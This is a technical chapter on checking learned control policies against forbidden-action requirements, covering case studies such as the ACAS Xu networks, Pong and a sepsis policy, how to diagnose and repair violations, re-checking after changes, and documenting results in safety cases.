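Forbidding every action that can lead to death would not work for the sepsis patients, because 12.49% of them die even under the best policy. Every action for a newly admitted patient can lead to death, so the program would forbid everything. During training, Gross instead forbade any action that gave a lower chance of survival than the best one available. He used the model to calculate the best actions in each state, and whenever the policy chose a different action, a shield replaced it with one of these at random.

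This standard requires solving the full model, which already produces an optimal policy. That policy only gives an action for each numbered state. Gross still trained a network, partly because the network takes 47 measurements as input, such as vital signs and laboratory values, and might therefore generalize to patients outside the model.

### The early ACAS Xu networks in closed loop

The ten properties that Katz and colleagues wrote for the early ACAS Xu prototype's networks concern single advisories. Bak and Tran point out that meeting such properties doesn't prove that the aircraft avoid each other. Whether they do also depends on how the ownship responds to a turn advisory and what the networks advise in the following seconds.

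Distances and angles are continuous, so a program has to follow whole sets of states instead of building the chain one state at a time. Clavière and colleagues followed these sets forwards in time. They assumed that both aircraft fly at the same altitude, that the ownship flies at 700 feet per second and the intruder at 600, and that the intruder never turns. Each encounter begins when the intruder comes within 8,000 feet. They divided all possible initial positions and headings into 198,764 small boxes.

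For each box, their program calculates a larger box that contains every position the aircraft can reach in the next second. It also calculates limits on the network's scores to find which advisories are possible anywhere in the current box. If there are several, it follows each separately. It repeats this for up to 20 seconds or until the intruder is out of range. If no box touches the zone within 500 feet of the ownship, the encounter is safe. If one does, the program splits the initial box into eight smaller ones and tries again, at most twice.

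After about twelve days of computing, they had proved safety for 90.3% of the initial states. The remaining 9.7% aren't necessarily dangerous, because the boxes also contain positions that the aircraft never reach. Marzari and colleagues note that this overestimate grows with the number of steps in such analyses. Coverage was lowest, at about 75% of the initial states, when the intruder approached from the front left or front right. Clavière and colleagues suggest that an aircraft could switch to a more robust controller in the unproved cases.

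Bak and Tran instead worked backwards, as in the cart example, but they kept the policy fixed and looked for the states from which it leads to a collision. They allowed speeds of 100 to 1,200 feet per second for the ownship and up to 1,200 for the intruder. All their other assumptions favoured the system. They assumed that the sensors were perfect, the ownship followed each advisory instantly, and the intruder flew straight at a constant speed.

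The check divides all the possible collisions into 1,267,200 sets. For each set, the program calculates where the aircraft must have been one second earlier, given the last advisory. It then rounds these earlier states to a grid and runs the network on each grid point, keeping only the states in which the network gives that advisory. It repeats this, going back one second at a time. If no earlier states remain, the collisions in that set can't happen in the rounded system. If the program reaches a state in which the aircraft are more than 60,760 feet apart, it has found a complete route from a permitted start to a collision.

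The program usually found such a route in less than a minute. Bak and Tran replayed the routes on the original networks without rounding, and the replays also ended in collisions. In one case, the two aircraft would not have collided without the system. The aircraft using it was already moving away from the intruder's path when the system directed it to turn, and the turn took it back in front of the intruder.

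Another case ended in a collision after 159 seconds. A few seconds earlier, the advisory had switched from a weak left turn to a strong right turn. At that moment, the network's input for the intruder's direction jumped from −π to π, which are the same angle. Bak and Tran consider this jump a strong candidate for the cause.

They also looked for conditions under which the system is safe. They proved in 32 minutes that the rounded system has no collisions when the ownship flies at 1,000 feet per second or more. The proof failed between 950 and 1,000 feet per second, and they found a collision in the original system at 964 feet per second.

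The proof checks the aircraft's positions only once per second. If two aircraft fly head-on toward each other, each at 1,100 feet per second, they cross the 1,000-foot-wide collision zone in less than half a second and could pass through it between checks. Bak and Tran say that existing methods could extend their analysis to cover all moments between checks, as the analysis by Clavière and colleagues already does.

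Random testing also finds some of these collisions but misses the most surprising ones. Bak and Tran found about 17 collisions per batch of 1.5 million simulated encounters at equal altitude. They found an average of one collision per 14 batches when the aircraft started at different altitudes. In 150 million simulations at equal altitude, the fastest ownship involved in a collision flew at 452 feet per second, while the backward search found a collision at 882 feet per second.

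## Acting on a failed check

When a check reports a violation, engineers have to find the cause before they change anything. The fault may be in the policy, the requirement, the surrogate or the verifier's bounds, and sometimes the reported state can't occur at all.

### Finding the cause

The quickest test is to replay the state. Engineers give it to the deployed policy, complete with its sensor software, tie rule and mask, and record the action. They can then go down this table and stop at the first row that applies:

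| Cause | Test | Example on the cart |
|---|---|---|
| Surrogate or loose bounds | The deployed policy takes a permitted action in the state | A surrogate accelerates at (1,1), where the policy brakes |
| Impossible state | No start, disturbance or sensor reading can produce the state | The unused bit pattern for speed 3 |
| Faulty requirement | The action is harmless, or the written rule differs from what its authors meant | A policy accelerates at (1,0) on a level track |
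| Faulty policy | None of the above applies | The policy accelerates at (1,2) |

If the policy takes a permitted action when a state is replayed, this rules out a violation only in that state. Another state in the same region may still lead to a violation, so engineers have to check the network directly or tighten the bounds.

When a requirement covers a whole run, checking a reported failure means replaying a run instead of a single state. König and colleagues did this for a car that must climb out of a valley within 200 steps. Their verifier couldn't prove success for 2,737 small ranges of starting positions, so they simulated 1,024 runs from each. At least one run failed in 2,698 of these ranges, which leaves at most 39 false alarms. Loose bounds mattered more in the pole-balancing task. There they split the starting region behind each reported violation into 16 parts and repeated the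 calculation. In 16 of 21 cases, every part stayed safe beyond the step at which the violation had appeared.

Engineers shouldn't call a state impossible just because it never came up in testing. A restart while the cart is moving, for example, could still put it at (1,2).

Replay can't reveal a faulty requirement, because the policy does take the action that the rule forbids. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues, 2025) contains an accidental example. A delivery vehicle must reach its goal in at least 60% of missions and collide in at most 10%. The model uses 2 for a collision and 3 for reaching the goal, but the printed formulas swap the two, so they require a collision in at least 60% of missions and an arrival in at most 10%. The vehicle reached its goal in 60.4% of modelled missions and collided in 5.8%, so it would fail both formulas.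 The study reports that it passed, so the swap is probably a misprint, but the same mistake in a real query would make a good policy fail the check.

### Changing the action in one state

The cart's violation at (1,2) is a fault in the policy. Suppose the network's scores there are 0.42 for accelerate, 0.40 for hold and 0.31 for brake.

If the cart takes its actions from a table, the engineers can change the entry from A to B. If it runs the network, they need an overriding rule in the deployed software instead:

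```
def repaired(s):
    if s == (1, 2):
        return B
    return policy(s)
```

Another option is to mask the forbidden action, so that the cart takes the action with the next-highest score. With "accelerate" removed, that action is "hold", at 0.40. The masked policy passes the check, because the requirement forbids only accelerating, but the cart still collides. A rule that makes the cart brake instead lets it stop in time.

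Masking does work with the stricter rule that the engineers derived by working backwards from the collision. That rule also forbids holding at (1,2), so only braking remains. With a mask, nobody has to choose the replacement action, and where several actions are safe, the network's ranking of them is kept. But masking relies on a complete list of forbidden actions.

In a continuous state space, a repair has to cover the whole violating region. The faulty network from the earlier example accelerates at every gap between 0.25 and 0.75, but a solver might return only 0.5. A rule for that gap alone would leave the network accelerating at all the others. If the engineers can't compute the region exactly, they can apply the rule to an over-approximation of it, but this also changes the action in some harmless states.

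### A counterexample in a simple game of Pong

Bastani and colleagues repaired a policy for a simplified game of Pong. A ball bounces off the top and sides of a screen 30 units wide and 20 high, and the player moves an 8-unit paddle along the bottom. The game ends if the ball gets past the paddle. They trained a network that survived all 250 steps in each of 50 test games, then used VIPER to extract a tree with 31 nodes, which also played perfectly.

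The goal was to prove that the tree never loses, however long the game lasts. It is enough to show that a ball starting in the upper half of the screen always returns there, because the same argument then applies again. The check assumed that the ball moves at least one unit vertically per step, so it can travel down the screen and back up in at most 40 steps. Linear conditions described the movements of the ball and paddle over those steps, and Z3, a general-purpose solver, searched for a game in which the ball doesn't return.

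Z3 found a counterexample for the tree. When the ball starts near the edge of the screen, the paddle moves back and forth and can miss it, a fault that 50 perfect games had not revealed. The original network didn't have this fault, although Bastani and colleagues point out that it might have others. The fault was real for the tree, but if they had planned to deploy the network, the counterexample would have been an artefact of using the tree as a surrogate.

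The researchers examined the counterexample, found a region where the tree took a clearly bad action, and tried two separate repairs. The first added a node at the top of the tree that overrides the rest of the tree in that region by choosing a safer action. The second left the tree unchanged and lengthened the paddle from 8 units to 9. They reran the solver after each repair, and both times it proved in just under five seconds that the tree never loses.

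The second proof holds only for a game with the longer paddle. In a physical system, the equivalent would be to fit stronger brakes and keep the policy. This can be a sensible repair, but the engineers then have to make sure every unit has the new brakes.

### When the last action comes too late

Changing the action just before a collision doesn't always prevent it. The retrained cart from the previous section accelerated at (2,1) and arrived at (0,2), where even braking fails, so the repair has to change the decision at (2,1).

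Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues (2026), in *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers*, automate this search. Their controllers divide the state space into cells, take one action per cell and run as logic circuits. When the verifier finds a possible collision, the program looks for a safer action in the last state before it. If there isn't one, it goes back a step and looks for an action that keeps the system safe for two steps, and so on. Fixing separate failures may require different actions in the same cell, so a solver then looks for a single action per cell that resolves all the failures and stays close to the original policy. The resulting patch adds a correction to the controller's output only in the repaired cells.

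The repair method was tested on a simulated car that follows another car travelling at constant speed. Five controllers, trained in the same way from different random seeds, collided in 12% to 33% of 1,000 test runs. After the repair, the verifier proved all five safe for an unlimited time, and their average reward rose from 2,434 to 3,861. The simulated car can brake at 100 m/s², about ten times the limit for a real car, so the result is weak evidence of how the method would perform in real traffic.

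Kresse and colleagues also compared patches with retraining. For retraining, they mixed the failing states, labelled with full braking, with 100,000 safe examples of the original behaviour. All four methods in this table knew in advance which states make a collision unavoidable:

| Controller | Repair | Proved safe | Time (s) | States changed | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic circuit | Patch | Yes | 2 | 8.2% | 0.036 |
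| Logic circuit | Retraining | Yes | 25 | 96.9% | 0.324 |
| ReLU network | Patch | Not checked | 88 | 1.2% | 0.003 |
| ReLU network | Retraining | Yes | 1,760 | 47.8% | 0.036 |

The third column from the right includes verification time for every network except the patched ReLU network. The verifier didn't support the structure the patch created, so the smallest repair in the table has no proof. Engineers should check which network structures their verifier supports before choosing a repair.

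The share of changed states overstates how drastic retraining is, because it counts any change above a millionth on a scale from −1 to 1. The average change is more informative, and for the logic circuits it was nine times as large after retraining as after patching. The ReLU network was safer than most of the circuits to begin with, so its figures aren't directly comparable with theirs.

A patch can also remove a reported violation that may not be real. Another of their controllers, which steers a car around obstacles, had no collisions in 1,000 test runs, but the verifier reported a possible one at the third step. The program changed 39 cells in 42 seconds, and the controller then passed. Kresse and colleagues don't know whether these cells contained rare failures or false alarms caused by loose bounds, but engineers may not need to find out when a repair is this small.

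### Retraining on the violating region

Some policies can't be patched, or have so many faults that patching is impractical. Marzari and colleagues suggest using the computed violating regions to decide where a policy needs more training. *Enumeration-Guided Training of Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Safety Certificates* (2026) applies a similar idea to a network that estimates which states are safe. The method draws training examples from whole violating regions because a region's shape is hard to infer from isolated counterexamples.

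König and colleagues tested how much the counterexamples contribute. They started with decision trees that had failed verification and repeated three steps:

1. The verifier finds a set of states that breaks the requirement and traces it back to an earlier region. Training from the violating states themselves would be useless, because the failure has already happened there.
2. The tree trains further, with half of its runs starting in these regions and half in the usual starting positions. The second half helps it retain what it has already learned.
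3. The verifier checks the new tree and rejects it if it does worse than the old one.

A control group went through the same loop, but all its training runs began in the usual starting positions.

For the car in the valley, none of the original trees could be proved to reach the goal from every starting position. After at most five rounds, 53 of 60 runs had produced a fully proved tree, compared with 46 of 60 in the control group. Average reward rose from 84 to 92 in both groups. Most of the improvement therefore came from further training combined with repeated checks. The counterexamples added a little, but that difference is uncertain because the 60 runs started from only six distinct policies.

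The counterexamples helped more in the pole-balancing task. The average number of steps the verifier could prove safe rose from 63.8 to at least 85.1 after two rounds, a level the control group needed ten rounds to reach. The final averages were at least 92.7 with counterexamples and 85.2 in the control group. The verifier did not prove any tree safe for all 200 steps, mostly because it ran out of memory. The trees also became worse at the task: their average reward fell from 496 to 423, compared with 477 in the control group. König and colleagues think this may be because the additional training stopped at step 200, while the reward counts up to 500 steps.

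### Checking again after every change

A repair can lead the policy into states it never reached before. Under the cart's original table, no state leads to (0,1). Once the engineers change (1,2) to brake, the cart rolls from there into (0,1), where the entry is B and the cart stops. If that entry had been H, the repaired cart would have hit the obstacle one step later, and the rule against accelerating would not have detected this.

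A repair can also break a different requirement. Suppose engineers add a rule that bridge 3 always gets major maintenance when it is in serious condition. This costs 2 units of the budget each time, which may leave too little money when bridge 1 needs it. The engineers therefore have to recheck every requirement, not just the one that failed.

If an edit changes a known set of table entries, a step-wise check needs to cover only those entries, because the actions in the others have not changed. A check of reachable states must restart from the earliest step the edit affects. In a spacecraft-docking task, Kresse and colleagues saved time by restarting from a later step after each repair, but they accepted the controller only after a complete pass that needed no repairs.

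None of the old results apply after retraining. The five car controllers differed only in their random seed, but their collision rates ranged from 12% to 33%.

Compressing a network by storing its weights with fewer digits can also change which action it chooses when two actions score almost equally. Even changes that should preserve every action can affect a check's result. When König and colleagues pruned unnecessary branches from their pole-balancing trees, rounding errors near the branch limits changed the average number of steps proved safe from 64.1 to 63.5.

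Changes outside the network can also cause a forbidden action. If an update to the cart's sensor software made every gap read one cell too high, the cart would accelerate at (1,0) even though the network file hadn't changed.

### What to write down

A result is useful later only if other engineers can tell exactly what it covers. The published check of the ACAS Xu tables has gaps that make its exact coverage difficult to determine.

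For the repaired cart, a record could look like this:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Policy version | Checksums of the network file, sensor software, tie rule and override at (1,2) |
| State domain | True gaps 0 to 3 and speeds 0 to 2, except (0,2): eleven states |
| Requirement | Never accelerate at (0,0), (1,1) or (2,1); never hold or accelerate at (0,1), (1,2) or (2,2) |
| Method and result | One query per state on the cart's own computer, with the checking program's version; no violations |
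| Assumptions | Exact sensor, level track, working brakes, no start at (0,2) |
| Counterexamples | Previous version accelerated at (1,2); confirmed by replay; fault in the policy; override added |

A checksum is a short code calculated from a file, and in practice it changes whenever the file does. Engineers can confirm that they have deployed the version they checked by comparing its checksum with that of the software on the cart.

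The record should also include queries that timed out, so that nobody mistakes an undecided requirement for a passed one. Old counterexamples are worth keeping as tests. Running a new version of the policy on all of them takes moments and shows whether an old fault has returned, although it can't replace a full check.

### Where the check fits in a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Imrie and colleagues propose a method called AMLAS-RL for building one around a policy trained by reinforcement learning. It has six stages, each with its own documents. They don't discuss forbidden-action checks specifically, but the items in the cart's record would fit as follows:

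| Stage | Main documents | Item from the record |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Scoping | Safety requirements for the component | Harm to prevent |
| 2. Requirements | Requirements for the policy | Scope and forbidden actions |
| 3. Data management | Plans for training, testing and verification | State domain, method, assumptions |
| 4. Learning | Trained policy, development log, test results | Policy version |
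| 5. Verification | Verification results and log | Result and counterexamples |
| 6. Deployment | Integration tests, log of erroneous behaviour | Evidence for or against the assumptions |

An independent team writes the verification plan. The developers don't see it while they build the policy, so they can't tune the policy to pass the plan's tests.

Imrie and colleagues applied the method to the simulated delivery vehicle. Besides the limits on arrivals and collisions, it had to spend no more than 20 time steps per mission in unsafe zones. The verification team combined ordinary tests, tests that started close to an obstacle, and a model checker that analysed a simplified Markov chain estimated from 5,000 runs:

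| | Reached goal | Average steps in unsafe zones | Collisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Required | At least 60% | At most 20 | At most 10% |
| 500 ordinary tests | 60.8% | 15.5 | 5.4% |
| 250 tests near an obstacle | 57.6% | 23.5 | 7.6% |
| Model checking | 60.4% | 17.5 | 5.8% |

The vehicle failed two requirements when it started near an obstacle, so Imrie and colleagues advise going back to Stage 3 to revise the plans. The model checker had not revealed the problem because it averages its figures over all starting positions.

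The passed checks are also weaker evidence than they look. With 500 tests, a measured rate of 60.8% is consistent with a true rate from about 56% to 65%. And an average of 15.5 steps in unsafe zones doesn't show that every mission stayed below 20.

A step-wise check could add evidence that doesn't depend on sampling, for example by proving that the vehicle never drives both wheels forward when its sensors show an obstacle directly ahead. Imrie and colleagues are sceptical of requirements for individual decisions and prefer to examine sequences of steps, because developers usually don't know in advance which actions are safe in which states. If engineers have a model of the dynamics, they can derive the forbidden actions from it, as they did for the cart. Without one, they can still write rules for obvious cases and leave the rest to testing.

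The log from Stage 6 can show that an assumption was wrong. If it records the cart at (0,2), the state the engineers excluded from the check, they have to find out how the cart got there before relying on the result again.
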